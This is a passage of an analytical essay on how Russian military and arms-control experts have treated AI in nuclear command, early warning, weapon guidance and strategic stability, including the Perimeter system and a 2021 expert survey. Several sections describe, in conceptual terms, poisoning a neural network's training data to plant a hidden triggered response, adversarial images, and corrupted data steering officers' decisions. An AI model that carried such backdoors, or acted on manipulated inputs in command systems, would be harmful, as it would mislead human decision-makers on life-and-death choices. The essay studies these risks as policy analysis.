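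Zvenigorodsky, Zyryanov and Ulshin (2023) also studied air conditioning, in *The Use of Neural Network Regulators to Improve the Energy Efficiency*, which covers ventilation in a buried structure. Two of the three work at an Air Force training and research centre. The neural network would control the equipment, adjusting the air supply to save energy, whereas the 2018 model only forecast equipment failure. The three researchers judged this economically worthwhile in systems that move large volumes of air. The study does not come from the missile forces, but command posts and missile silos are also buried structures.

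Unmanned vehicles are another form of support. The commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, Sergey Karakayev, told the newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the forces' drone fleet had more than doubled in 2025 compared with 2024. TASS reported that the missile forces had set up a service for unmanned systems and planned to buy multipurpose machines for support, reconnaissance and strikes. Unlike the logistics model, these drones are already in use, but Karakayev did not say in these remarks that they use AI.

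Support systems like these get little attention in debates about nuclear war. Shakirov recommends that governments study how AI in such systems could affect functions critical to nuclear command and control. A wrong forecast about a cooling unit is normally a maintenance problem, but it could disrupt those functions if the unit cools the computers in a command post.

### Recognising an attack

AI would have a harder task in early warning. Stefanovich expects it to contribute mainly by assessing the threat and predicting the damage, which would help commanders understand the scale and source of an attack and the attacker's possible intentions, and quickly prepare a suitable response. Once commanders turned to retaliation, machine learning could help move forces out of the path of incoming warheads and adjust the retaliation plan as new data arrived. He does not name any system in service that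 does any of this.

Recognising a signal is a narrower task than judging an attacker's intentions, and the technology for it is more advanced. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russian systems for collecting sensor data already use neural networks to recognise visual, radar and underwater sound signals in real time. But the study covers conventional command, and networks that recognise a tank or a ship may be little help in recognising a rare event such as a missile attack.

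Software also cannot make up for missing sensors. The blog Russian strategic nuclear forces (2025) reported in December 2025 that the space segment of Russia's early warning system was "not in good shape". Without a satellite to see a launch, warning would depend more on ground radars, which detect missiles later.

Military authors also describe people checking what the equipment reports. In one account quoted in Shakirov's bibliography, radars and command posts registered a missile launch, and personnel then analysed the missile's flight to decide whether the report was valid. Another military text in the bibliography argues that commanders must decide better and faster as war speeds up, and that they need large amounts of varied and contradictory data to do so. An officer who has only a few minutes to resolve contradictions will want a program that does it for him, and will have little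 time to check its answer.

### Guidance and decoys

The encyclopedia listed missile guidance first among intelligent weapons, and Stefanovich sees targeting as the most promising field for machine learning. A program could recognise types of target in images, locate their vulnerable parts and help distribute warheads among the targets. He concludes that the Avangard, a manoeuvring hypersonic glide vehicle, needs intelligent guidance on board because it is extremely difficult to guide from outside during flight. Warheads could also travel with "smart" decoys or change course at random to evade interceptors.

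Stefanovich includes the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that might also gather information or lay mines. AI would be useful for each of these tasks, but dangerous if a drone got out of control or met another state's drones at sea. The weapons exist, but he describes AI on board as something they need or might have. His forecasts about guidance rest on less evidence than the 2018 study of failing equipment, although they concern far more important functions.

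### Burenok on machines that decide

The most prominent Russian military author on AI is Vasily Burenok, a retired major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He previously headed the 46th Central Research Institute, which studies future armaments for the Defence Ministry. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink 2021) reviews Burenok's April 2021 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, in which he complains that Russian authors call almost any programmed device AI. In his view, an AI system has to make decisions under great uncertainty, using incomplete and varied information, and improve its own software as it operates.

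Burenok argues that AI could do more than automation if it adapted to new situations. Engineers can write algorithms for a weapon because its task is limited, but nobody can write them for every decision a commander may face, because situations in war do not repeat themselves. Automated systems therefore only prepare the initial information. Burenok expects each AI system to handle a limited range of tasks, since a machine with the breadth of a human being would cost too much to build and work less efficiently.

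The argument against fixed rules is sound, but it also counts against programs that learn from examples. If situations in war do not repeat, past battles are an uncertain guide for a neural network too. Burenok answers that systems must keep learning while they work, but this would hardly help in a nuclear exchange that might be over within an hour.

Burenok lists nine areas in which armed forces could use AI. Several match the missile forces' own proposals: monitoring the condition of equipment, logistics, processing reconnaissance data, and command. Others, such as propaganda and cyberattack, have little direct connection to nuclear forces. He also expects quantum computers to break an enemy's codes almost instantly, which would be a serious problem for any system that transmits encrypted launch orders.

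He acknowledges that much remained unsolved. Designers needed ways to put political and military knowledge into a form that machines could use, and to model human reasoning from mixed and incomplete information. They also needed dialogue in ordinary language, including informal commands given when lives were at risk, control algorithms that absorbed new intelligence, and systems that gained skills with use. Civilian language models have since made ordinary dialogue with a computer routine, but this does not mean that their judgement would be reliable under wartime conditions.

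Other military authors expect more from AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite articles in which authors claim that AI can make decisions amid the uncertainty of war, and others in which they forecast that it might raise the effectiveness of weapons five to fifteen times. Such a forecast means little unless its authors specify the weapon, its task and how they measure effectiveness. Some military authors, including Protasov and his co-authors, connect AI with deterrence. Russian authors are more cautious about autonomous combat robots, which they expect to take 10 to 15 years to develop.

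### Human control and Perimeter

The Russian terms for "automated" and "automatic" are easy to confuse in translation. An automated system (*avtomatizirovannaya*) leaves some functions to people, while an automatic one (*avtomaticheskaya*) runs without them. The ASU is an automated system, as its name indicates, so a launch order can pass through a highly automated network and still depend on a person's decision to send it.

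Burenok ends his article by warning against the automatic kind. In his view, designers who let any system, however perfect, plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking humanity down "a very risky path". This partly conflicts with his definition of an AI system, which requires it to improve its own software. He seems to want machines that adapt within limits set by their designers, but Fink's review does not record where he would set them.

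According to CSIS, official Russian military writings on ordinary command systems also leave the final decision, and responsibility for it, to the commander. In these writings, AI processes sensor data and forecasts how an engagement will develop. It might predict losses and how far and fast troops will advance, then recommend courses of action.

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in English, is the system outsiders most readily associate with a machine-launched nuclear war. The Soviet Union built it to get launch orders to the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the usual chain of command. Its signal rockets would carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order in flight. Stefanovich therefore prefers to regard Perimeter as an additional circuit of nuclear command and control. He considers it theoretically possible that the system could issue and carry out launch orders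 by itself, but holds that a human always remains in the chain.

This is an informed analyst's judgement, and outsiders cannot check it against the system's procedures. He also writes that a retaliatory strike could technically be fully automated, and that delegating the decision to machines in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. Such delegation would not require AI.

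Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, expressed the same worry in public when he told students and scientists in Tomsk that he was less afraid of giving in to NATO than of people surrendering "the right to strike back to a machine". The Kyiv Post reported the remark in English in *Russian deputy prime minister fears robot-launched nuclear strike*. The remark shows that the idea of letting a machine retaliate was familiar in government, but not that there was any plan to adopt it.

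Stefanovich is more troubled by a less visible change, in which officers would keep the formal right to decide but form their whole picture of events from a machine's conclusions. An enemy who corrupted the data, or the program that interprets them, could then influence the decision without touching the launch system. Requiring a human to decide protects against this only if the officer also has independent information and enough time to use it.

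### The ministry's programme

Between 2018 and 2022, AI moved from scattered studies into official military planning. In 2018 the Defence Ministry opened ERA, a research campus on the Black Sea coast, with neural networks and intelligent data processing among its priorities. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and at first treated AI chiefly as a scientific and economic matter, but in 2020 Vladimir Putin called it a military priority needed to counter American and NATO advantages. Puranen and Kukkola record that in 2021 AI became a priority of the state armaments programme for 2027–2033. Citing Shakirov, they add that in 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces.

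Colonel General Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in January 2021 that self-learning AI should be used for purposes ranging from intelligence and weapons control to strategic forecasting and decision-making. DAIO's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study by Katarzyna Zysk, says that Russia's leaders pursued military AI with growing urgency and saw advanced weapons technology as decisive for the country's place among the major powers.

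A concept and a place in the armaments programme show what the defence ministry wants to buy, but not how far AI has entered the nuclear forces. Puranen and Kukkola warn more generally that debates in military journals do not fully match what the ministry prepares for. Throughout the 2010s and early 2020s, while theorists wrote about wars decided by information, the ministry kept developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and for nuclear deterrence.

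### AI in Russian command systems by 2026

Most of what is known about AI in working Russian command systems comes from the war in Ukraine. Bondar based her study for CSIS on military journals, official statements and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels. She cautions that public information gives only a limited basis for judging how much AI the armed forces have deployed.

The Defence Ministry spent two decades on a network to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level. The ministry began with standards in the early 2000s and in 2013 adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, for its command computers. A tactical command system was used in exercises in 2016 and had gone into production by 2018, but in the field its data links were unreliable and it resisted jamming poorly. In Bondar's assessment, the state institutes responsible were good at familiar hardware such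 as missiles but badly suited to modern software. Some still used paper questionnaires to collect requirements for new systems.

In Ukraine the ministry shifted its effort to smaller programs with immediate uses. One of them, Glaz/Groza, turns a drone operator's mark on a video image into coordinates and firing data for artillery, which cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Since 2025 the ministry has also collected drone footage, flight data and strike records, partly to train AI models. There is a lot of this material because drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions, according to an officer of the Russian unmanned forces.

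Russian specialists rate AI for images and other sensor data at levels 6 to 9 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for equipment proven in use. They rate AI for text at only 1 to 3. Text matters because commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time preparing, presenting and approving documents. CSIS found no certified military text tools in operational use and expected Russian developers to adapt civilian language models.

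The ministry has since reported progress on both text and situational awareness. In Kommersant's *AI Has Already Become a Factor of Military Superiority* (2026), an interview published on 24 November, Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said that by September all six Russian force groupings were making some use of Svod, a set of digital services for sharing battlefield information. Kommersant reported separately that day that the ministry had also installed a reference and recommendation system based on a large language model in its confidential network. The low rating for text tools is therefore out of date in at least one respect, although such a system is much less advanced than one that plans operations.

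Shcherbinin said that Svod informs soldiers at various levels and is not an automated system for commanding troops. News reports of the same interview made this distinction less clearly. According to Kommersant's summary, the ministry was introducing AI to analyse the situation and already had some of it in combat trials. RIA Novosti described the technology as AI that makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov's description in December 2025 fell between these two. He said that AI would make decision-making by commanders more efficient, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025).

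None of these systems belongs to nuclear command and control. Some of the technology could be used there, especially image recognition and tools for reading documents. But AI for sensor data advanced in Ukraine because the army had plenty of examples and could test each version in combat. The missile forces can gather comparable data on worn components and supply deliveries, but they have to rely on exercises, simulations and a few false alarms for judging whether a nuclear attack has begun.

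## When did AI enter the analysis, and how much weight did it get?

Russian officers had discussed AI as a tool for the missile forces since at least 2009, when the forces' encyclopedia defined it. Analysts of strategic stability also asked whether such a tool, in Russian or American hands, could give either side a reason to strike first. The earliest Russian texts that clearly raise this question date from the second half of 2018. Passing mentions may well be older, but AI was not yet a standard topic in the analysis. In January 2019 Arbatov's study for the Carnegie Endowment did not include AI in its list of the outside influences on deterrence that recent literature had discussed most. The list consisted of missile defence, long-range precision weapons, third and threshold nuclear states, space weapons and, "more recently", cyber threats.

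### The first texts, 2018 and 2019

Much of the early discussion took place at international meetings. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a two-year project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability, with workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. The Russian International Affairs Council published an account of the Beijing meeting, where participants agreed that nuclear powers would soon use the new technologies to modernise their strategic weapons. One possible use was to have "weak" AI, meaning programs built for a narrow task, estimate the probability of a missile launch, which could give commanders extra time to decide whether and how to retaliate.

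On 1 November 2018 the same council published an article by Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center on the threats from lethal autonomous weapons. He argued, among other things, that machine learning and autonomy blur the line between tactical and strategic missions. He treated AI as a component of autonomous weapons.

Pavel Sharikov, a Russian specialist on the United States, connected AI with cyberattack instead. In *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons*, Sharikov (2018) asked how the military use of AI changes "the classic model of stability in a nuclear world". This is the most direct version of the question in the texts from that year. He expected AI to make war more likely in several ways, for example by giving hackers more targets. His article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American journal, so he was addressing foreign readers at least as much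 as colleagues in Moscow.

Three more texts appeared in May 2019. Stefanovich's article on AI and nuclear weapons, published on 6 May, described the missile forces' own research. Of the early texts, it comes closest to treating AI as a separate factor, because it linked AI to nuclear weapons directly, rather than through autonomous weapons or hacking. On 21 May the experts at the Foreign Ministry discussed AI briefly, and Karaganov and Suslov gave it a paragraph in their report. SIPRI also published the first volume of its project that month.

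That volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin 2019), contains essays by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Its preface describes the project as a first attempt at a nuanced analysis of a subject that nobody had studied systematically. By this measure, Russian analysts took up AI at about the same time as their Western colleagues, but only two of the 14 experts were Russian. Dimitri Scheftelowitsch worked on mathematical optimisation at a German university, and Petr Topychkanov, formerly of the Carnegie Moscow Center, was on SIPRI's own staff.

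Most of the examples in Topychkanov's chapter on autonomy in Russian nuclear forces are of older kinds of automation. He cites General Ivan Anureev, a consultant to the Soviet General Staff, who described in the early 1970s how computers were used in missile defence. They helped radars scan and track, combined many readings to remove random errors, and chose within microseconds the order in which to hit a group of targets. By some estimates, research on missile defence and early warning from the 1950s to the early 1970s cost the Soviet Union more than its missile and space programmes combined, and computers made up a significant part of that cost.

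He also describes how Perimeter, the back-up system for sending launch orders, is supposed to work. A person can activate it, or it can activate itself when its sensors confirm a nuclear attack. It then sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff. If there is no reply, the request goes to the nuclear briefcase, and after that to any command centre of the Strategic Missile Forces. Perimeter starts the retaliation only if none of them replies, and authorised commanders can cancel the process at any stage. A few fixed rules are enough to run this process, so it does not require machine learning.

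Topychkanov concludes that the principle of a human in the loop still holds, though the system allows fully automated operation. As he describes it, people can stop a launch, but nobody has to approve one. This is a weaker safeguard than the one Stefanovich describes, in which a human always remains in the chain. Specialists also disagree about whether the full system ever worked. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, edited by Podvig, says that only the signal rockets did, whereas Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the missile forces and the General Staff, described the whole system as operational.

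In this chapter, Topychkanov reverses the usual question about new technology by asking how much autonomy Russia's nuclear doctrine requires. Perimeter suits a state that plans to retaliate after an attack. If Russia moved towards limited pre-emptive strikes, it would need calibrated plans that could change with circumstances, and Perimeter would matter less. Topychkanov's analysis helps explain Russian forces, but he does not treat AI as a factor that changes strategic stability.

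### Karasev's cyber factors

Pavel Karasev, a senior researcher at IMEMO, made a much fuller attempt to fit AI into the concept. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev, 2020) starts from the 1990 joint statement, whose central idea he considers still relevant. He argues that analysts also need to work out the influence of another factor, the latest information and communications technologies, "including artificial intelligence (AI) systems". AI is therefore one part of this factor, along with cyber weapons and the digital equipment of nuclear command.

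Karasev found little to draw on in official documents. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review warned of threats to nuclear command from space and cyberspace, and a 2013 Russian policy paper described the hostile use of information technology as a threat to strategic stability, but he could not tell whether either was meant to cover AI. He found much research on cyber vulnerabilities, AI in command systems and autonomous weapons, but thought that specialists had not examined these subjects together. The title of a 2019 article he cites, by the Russian analyst Vilovatykh, calls AI a factor in future military policy, not in strategic stability.

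Karasev begins with AI's direct effects on a first strike, which he thinks depend heavily on the scenario. If autonomous drones could find missile submarines at sea, an attacker would have more reason to strike first. If a country plans to launch on warning, as he says Russia does, better analysis of sensor data could reduce the risk of a launch by mistake. He therefore thinks AI has equally great potential to strengthen or weaken stability. He saw no serious proof that the proposed systems would be effective, and almost no specific examples. Any assessment could only be hypothetical, since nobody had experience of the new technologies in nuclear command.

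Karasev is more definite about errors and attacks. A neural network needs an accurate model of its task, plenty of good data and enough computing power. An enemy who tampers with the training data can plant what he calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden response that a particular pattern later triggers. Even a network trained on clean data can fail, because tiny changes to an image may completely alter what it recognises. Ordinary protection against hackers does not cover these attacks, so he proposes a separate category of "cognitive attack weapons", which exploit the way people or programs process information. In a combined attack, an intruder would first break into a system and then alter the data before it reached the officer on duty.

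Older nuclear equipment had some protection because it was custom-built, outdated and cut off from public networks. Karasev thought these advantages were disappearing. The Russian Defence Ministry had announced that the Strategic Missile Forces would switch completely to digital transmission by 2020, and an upgrade may introduce new vulnerabilities. Isolation does not guarantee safety either, since the Stuxnet malware reached closed Iranian nuclear facilities, possibly on a storage device an employee connected.

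Finally, he argues that cyber weapons could increase the number of strategic players. Attackers in cyberspace can hide their identity, and many of their tools are for sale. A very powerful attack would still be expensive (he cites an estimate of $100 million for Stuxnet), but it would not require an advanced industrial base, so a small country could become a great cyber power. If such a country or a terrorist group could disrupt nuclear command, actors outside every arms control agreement would become part of the strategic equation. A model of an exchange between two known forces cannot represent them.

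Classifying AI with cyber weapons makes sense for false data and hidden instructions, since an attacker would often have to break into a computer to use them. It fits the search for submarines and mobile missiles poorly, because a state that analyses its own satellite images with AI does not need to hack anyone, and a network of reconnaissance satellites is neither cheap nor anonymous. In the exchange model, that state's advantage would appear as a larger share of launchers found, a number that had a large effect in the earlier example. An analyst who looks for AI only under cyber weapons could therefore miss the use that best fits the narrow sense of strategic stability.

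### The survey of December 2021

Fifteen months after Karasev's article, Savelyev, who worked at Karasev's institute, and Alexandria asked leading Russian specialists which factors mattered most. They later published the results in *Russia in Global Affairs*, which had also carried Karasev's article. They invited 24 people, and 20 answered. Each expert had an individual questionnaire and did not know who else was taking part, or how many. Most replied in writing, and some completed the form during an interview. The researchers promised all the experts anonymity.

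The main question was open-ended. Respondents had to list, in order of importance, the factors that had a tangible effect on strategic stability or would have one by 2036. They then rated each factor's influence in 2022, 2026 and 2036 as weak, moderate or significant, and suggested what to do about it. Nineteen respondents made 127 mentions, usually six or seven each, which Savelyev and Alexandria grouped into twenty factors. The remaining respondent saw nothing that could motivate a state to use nuclear weapons, and thought the only risk came from a combination of chance events and technical failures.

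The table lists the seven leading factors. Its last three columns show how many respondents rated each factor's influence as significant. Each respondent counts for five percentage points, so a difference of one or two answers means little.

| Factor | Named by | Average rank | Significant in 2022 | Significant in 2026 | Significant in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons | 18 (90%) | 2.7 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
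| Precision weapons | 17 (85%) | 4.2 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Missile defence | 16 (80%) | 4.9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyber weapons | 16 (80%) | 5.3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Third-country nuclear weapons | 15 (75%) | 3.1 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-strategic nuclear weapons | 15 (75%) | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Growing conflict between leading powers | 8 (40%) | 1.6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

AI is not among them, and the term does not occur anywhere in the article, including the table of forecasts, the recommendations and the closing pages. Some respondents may still have named it, because the article does not list all twenty factors, but the published numbers limit how many could have. The seven factors in the table account for 105 of the 127 mentions. Alexandria, who returned to the survey in her dissertation, adds four mentions of new means of delivering nuclear weapons. Three respondents named strategic offensive weapons and the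 treaties on them, one named anti-submarine defence, and at least one named the crisis of international institutions. That leaves about 13 mentions for the other nine factors. If each of these had at least one, none could have had more than five. So at most a quarter of the respondents listed AI as a separate factor, and probably far fewer did, if any.

Savelyev and Alexandria chose not to average the ranks because a rarely mentioned factor with a few high places would come out ahead. This objection is fair for growing conflict, which only eight people named, but it hardly applies to the six leading factors. Cyber weapons were on most lists, but the averages in the table, calculated from the published ranks, show that they were close to the bottom, which the percentages don't show. Nobody placed them above third, and eight of the sixteen who named them put them sixth. If Karasev's classification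 is any guide, AI would most naturally have belonged in the same group as cyber weapons.

Space weapons received nine first places, although Savelyev and Alexandria write that such weapons do not exist yet. The respondents were willing to name a future technology, so a preference for weapons already in service cannot alone explain the absence of AI. The published first places add up to twenty, one more than the number of people who gave lists. One respondent may have ranked two factors equally, or the count may be off by one, but neither would affect the order.

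Savelyev and Alexandria take the long list of factors as a sign that Russian experts disagree about what strategic stability is. But an open question will always produce some unusual answers, and the six leading factors received 97 of the 127 mentions (76 per cent), which also shows considerable agreement.

### The forecasts for 2026 and 2036

Savelyev and Alexandria chose 2026 as a forecast year because the extended New START would end then, and 2036 because a successor treaty might expire that year. New START ended on schedule without a successor, so the assumption behind the second date has already failed.

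The respondents expected the political conflict between the leading powers to become less important. Eight rated its influence as significant for 2022, six for 2026 and four for 2036. Savelyev and Alexandria attribute its low ranking for 2036 to how few people had named it, but the same people gave all three ratings, so this cannot explain the fall from eight to four. Two respondents had listed the conflict over Ukraine, and only one of them thought it would still have a significant influence in 2026. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, about two months after the survey, and the war was still going on in 2026.

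The survey's forecast about missile defence is harder to judge. Only one respondent expected missile defence to have a significant influence by 2026, but in May 2025 Russia and China put it near the centre of their joint statement because of the American Golden Dome programme. The survey was wrong about what governments would argue about. It may still have been right about the forces themselves, since some Russian military authors also think little of the existing American system.

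The respondents expected the influence of cyber weapons to change more than that of most factors. According to Alexandria's fuller figures, 11 of the 16 who named these weapons considered their influence weak in 2022, and 11 expected it to be significant by 2036. The experts therefore expected software to matter, but gradually and as a means of attacking computers. By November 2026 the Defence Ministry already had AI in combat trials. The trials show how quickly the armed forces took up a technology that hardly featured, if at all, in a forecast reaching to 2036. The AI was for conventional warfare, so the trials do not show that the respondents misjudged the nuclear balance.

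### What the respondents recommended

The respondents made 113 recommendations. Only one called for a military-technical response to other countries' actions, and almost all the rest involved talks, agreements or voluntary restraint. All the respondents thought the factors they had named would need attention by 2036. Fourteen wanted space weapons taken into account by 2026. The number was also fourteen for precision weapons, thirteen each for cyber weapons and non-strategic nuclear weapons, and eleven each for missile defence and third-country arsenals.

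Russian analysts were most willing to propose treaties for weapons that inspectors can count. Many wanted agreements on particular categories of precision weapons, and some wanted a successor to New START to cover the nuclear-capable ones. Some favoured a single agreement on all nuclear weapons, while others wanted separate treaties for strategic and non-strategic ones. They suggested starting with a dialogue between Russia, the United States and China to address the arsenals of third countries. None insisted on restoring the ABM Treaty's strict limits, although a few proposed a less restrictive version or a ban on interceptors in space.

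For space weapons, most respondents preferred a code of conduct, partly because such weapons would be hard to monitor and would probably also have civilian uses. A minority wanted a binding ban, above all on anti-satellite weapons. The measures proposed for cyber weapons were the weakest. Almost no one thought a general treaty possible, and one respondent thought the problem had no solution. The others suggested dialogue, joint investigation of incidents and unilateral promises not to interfere with early warning or with the satellites that serve nuclear command. A few wanted a legally binding ban on attacks against command systems and critical infrastructure. No one mentioned China as a partner in cyber talks, although Chinese participation often came up in answers on nuclear weapons and space.

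### Could the method have hidden AI?

Savelyev and Alexandria merged answers that looked similar. They put hypersonic missiles and prompt global strike under precision weapons, and the conflict over Ukraine under growing conflict between the powers. If a respondent wrote "cyber weapons and artificial intelligence", the mention of AI could have been lost in the same way. The recommendations on cyber weapons make it less likely that much was lost, because they deal with attacks on networks and satellites and contain nothing specific to AI. Publishing the original answers, without names, would show whether any mentions of AI were dropped.

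The questionnaire also came with sample tables to show respondents how to fill it in. If the samples contained real factors, they may have steered respondents towards familiar answers. The researchers did not use the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's replies and then answer again. This kept respondents from influencing one another, but it also meant that if one of them had thought of AI, the other nineteen had no chance to consider it.

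The choice of respondents probably mattered more. The researchers had looked for veterans, many of them with experience of official negotiations. Such people know best what has mattered in past talks, but they are less likely to follow machine learning than younger specialists such as Stefanovich and Karasev. The survey is therefore good evidence of what senior arms control experts had in mind in December 2021, but weaker evidence for the whole profession. It does not show that the respondents had considered and dismissed AI, because nobody asked them about it.

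The survey's date is another limit. The editors of *Russia in Global Affairs* noted that Savelyev and Alexandria had finished the article before the invasion, but maintained that its main position remained valid. That is generous, because the closing pages rely on contacts between Russian and Western officials and scientists, which were already shrinking. The survey also came almost a year before the release of ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The same twenty people might answer differently today, and repeating the questionnaire would be the simplest way to find out.

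### After the survey

AI was slow to gain prominence. In 2022 Bogdanov still placed it in the last group on his list, with cyber weapons. In her 2023 dissertation, Alexandria describes a "new vision" of strategic stability that had spread among Russian experts since about 2010 and would add precision, space and cyber weapons to the strategic equation. From the military doctrine and the national security strategy she derives an even shorter official list, with missile defence, strategic non-nuclear precision weapons and space weapons alongside nuclear missiles. Neither list includes AI. Her review of earlier research includes a 2020 IMEMO book on strategic stability and information technology, which Stefanovich co-wrote, but she cites it for its emphasis on nuclear deterrence.

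By 2025 at least one established author had separated AI from cyberweapons. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) lists artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons, military space activities and cyberweapons as separate keywords. He argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability. His classification is a clear change from Karasev's in the same journal, but it is only one author's. Stefanovich had already devoted an article to AI and nuclear weapons in 2019, so his classification is little evidence of whether the older treaty specialists have adopted his view.

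PIR Center's *Military AI Threats for International Security and Attempts of Regulating Military AI* (2026), a set of presentation slides, is mainly about military AI. Its title refers to international security, which is closer to the broad sense of strategic stability than to the narrow one. Under the heading "technological predetermination", the slides pair new technologies with military strategies: lasers, space sensors and supercomputers with the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hypersonic weapons with Prompt Global Strike in 2010, and communication networks with the American concept of multi-domain operations in 2018. In this scheme technology shapes strategy, whereas Topychkanov argued in 2019 that Russia's use of autonomy would also depend on its nuclear doctrine.

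## Why did technical assessments leave AI out for so long?

No study, Russian or Western, appears to examine directly why assessments of strategic stability began to cover AI so late. Several Russian authors have made remarks that could help explain the delay, but they made them for other reasons. Using the remarks as explanations is therefore an inference that has to be tested.

The delay is shorter than the history of AI suggests. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, but *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the final report of a SIPRI project (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), dates the field's revival to the beginning of the 2010s. The revival centred on machine learning, and before then analysts had little AI in the narrow sense to assess. From the revival until 2018, Russian specialists on strategic stability seem to have written very little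 about AI. From 2018 to about 2023 a few did, but senior treaty specialists still left it off their lists of factors. An explanation that fits one of these periods may not fit the other.

For each explanation, the table gives the closest statement by a Russian author and something else that should be true if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | What a Russian author says | What it predicts |
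|---|---|---|
| The narrow definition excludes AI | The original list held only what affects a first strike or the reply (Savelyev and Alexandria) | AI appears once analysts are free to use the broad sense |
| Analysts count weapons, and AI is not one | Parity suited treaties that satellites could verify (Bogdanov) | Other things that nobody can count are missing too |
| AI was there under other names | AI belongs with cyber factors (Karasev) | Older headings cover AI's uses and dangers |
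| Engineers and international relations scholars seldom read each other | The two communities "only occasionally overlap" (Shakirov) | Stability specialists do not cite military work on AI |
| The term was too loose | Authors call simple automation AI (Burenok, in Fink's review) | Other vaguely defined technologies are missing too |
| Secrecy and a weak industry left little to assess | Little is known about nuclear command systems (Karasev) | Other secret technologies are missing, but American AI attracts attention |
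| The technology was immature | There were almost no specific examples by 2020 (Karasev) | Other technologies not yet in use are missing too |

### The definition and the habit of counting

AI can meet the narrow definition because it could help an attacker find missiles or help a defender launch in time. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) asked the narrow question about the Poseidon underwater drone, then also known as Status-6. They concluded that even if automation helped the drone survive, it would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally. A finding like this is a reason to rank AI low in a technical assessment, but not to omit it.

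Russian supporters of the narrow sense do accept new factors. Bogdanov describes one approach, which he associates with Arbatov. It keeps nuclear deterrence at the centre and adds political and technological factors selectively, fitting each into new arms control agreements.

The December 2021 survey is a better test because Savelyev and Alexandria did not tell respondents which sense of strategic stability to use. Some respondents went far beyond the narrow sense, naming the crisis of international institutions and even the "strategic 'infantilism' of political elites". If the narrow definition alone had kept AI out, AI should have appeared among answers this broad, but it is absent from the published results.

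The habit of counting weapons better explains why the assessments left AI out. According to Bogdanov, numerical parity became the working measure of stability around 1970 because satellites could check it, it visibly gave the two powers equal status, and a single ceiling was easy to defend in parliament and explain to politicians without technical training. Software has none of these advantages. Satellites cannot photograph it, and it is hard to imagine what a ceiling on it would measure.

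Stefanovich's 2025 article puts machine learning in a "universal" group with heat-resistant materials and new propellants, separate from combat technologies, such as hypersonic engines, and support technologies, such as supercomputers and satellites. Analysts usually list hypersonic glide vehicles as a factor in strategic stability, but not the heat-resistant materials that keep them from burning up. Russia's updated nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024 also seems to focus on weapons rather than the technologies behind them. The new technological threats that Stefanovich picks out from it are all countable: aerial drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and space-based anti-satellite weapons.

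An exchange model can hide AI in a similar way, because it represents the search for mobile launchers only by the share that an attacker finds. The calculation is the same whether that share rises because of more satellites or better software, and an analyst who knows more about satellites will probably attribute the rise to them.

The main evidence against this explanation is that sixteen of the twenty respondents named cyber weapons, which nobody can count either. The habit of counting may explain why AI was missing from treaties and models, but not why people who listed cyber weapons did not also list AI.

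The long gap in treaty-making may also have contributed. After New START in 2010, Russia and the United States concluded no strategic arms treaty, a pause Bogdanov considers unprecedented in the history of arms control. With no new agreement to draft, nobody had to update the list of factors. Bogdanov does not link the pause to the omission of AI, but the dates fit, because machine learning revived just as the pause began.

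### AI under other headings

The assessments already covered much of what AI does, but under other headings. The items in Bogdanov's 2022 list on orbital information systems and on uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles linked into swarms partly overlap with AI. Military authors put AI under still other headings. A NATO Defense College review covers a group of Russian military articles that are largely about non-nuclear deterrence. One of them, by the retired colonels Vokin and Makarov, discusses the role of AI.

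Analysts recognised the danger of seeing false patterns in warning signs long before anyone proposed using machine learning to search for those signs. When silos became vulnerable during the Cold War, governments tried to get earlier warning by looking for combinations of signs that the other side was preparing a nuclear attack. Bogdanov writes that this undermined stability in a crisis because either side could misinterpret what it saw, and he refers to the alarm around the NATO exercise Able Archer in the autumn of 1983. Finding such patterns in large amounts of ambiguous information is now an obvious task for machine learning.

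The older headings did not cover everything, however. An analyst who thought of AI as more automation would have had no reason to look for the corrupted training data and deceptive images that Karasev warned about. Military authors could also have used the term "AI", as the missile forces' encyclopedia shows. The older headings therefore explain why AI was not listed separately, but they do not show that anyone had assessed what was new about it.

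### The divide between engineers and international relations scholars

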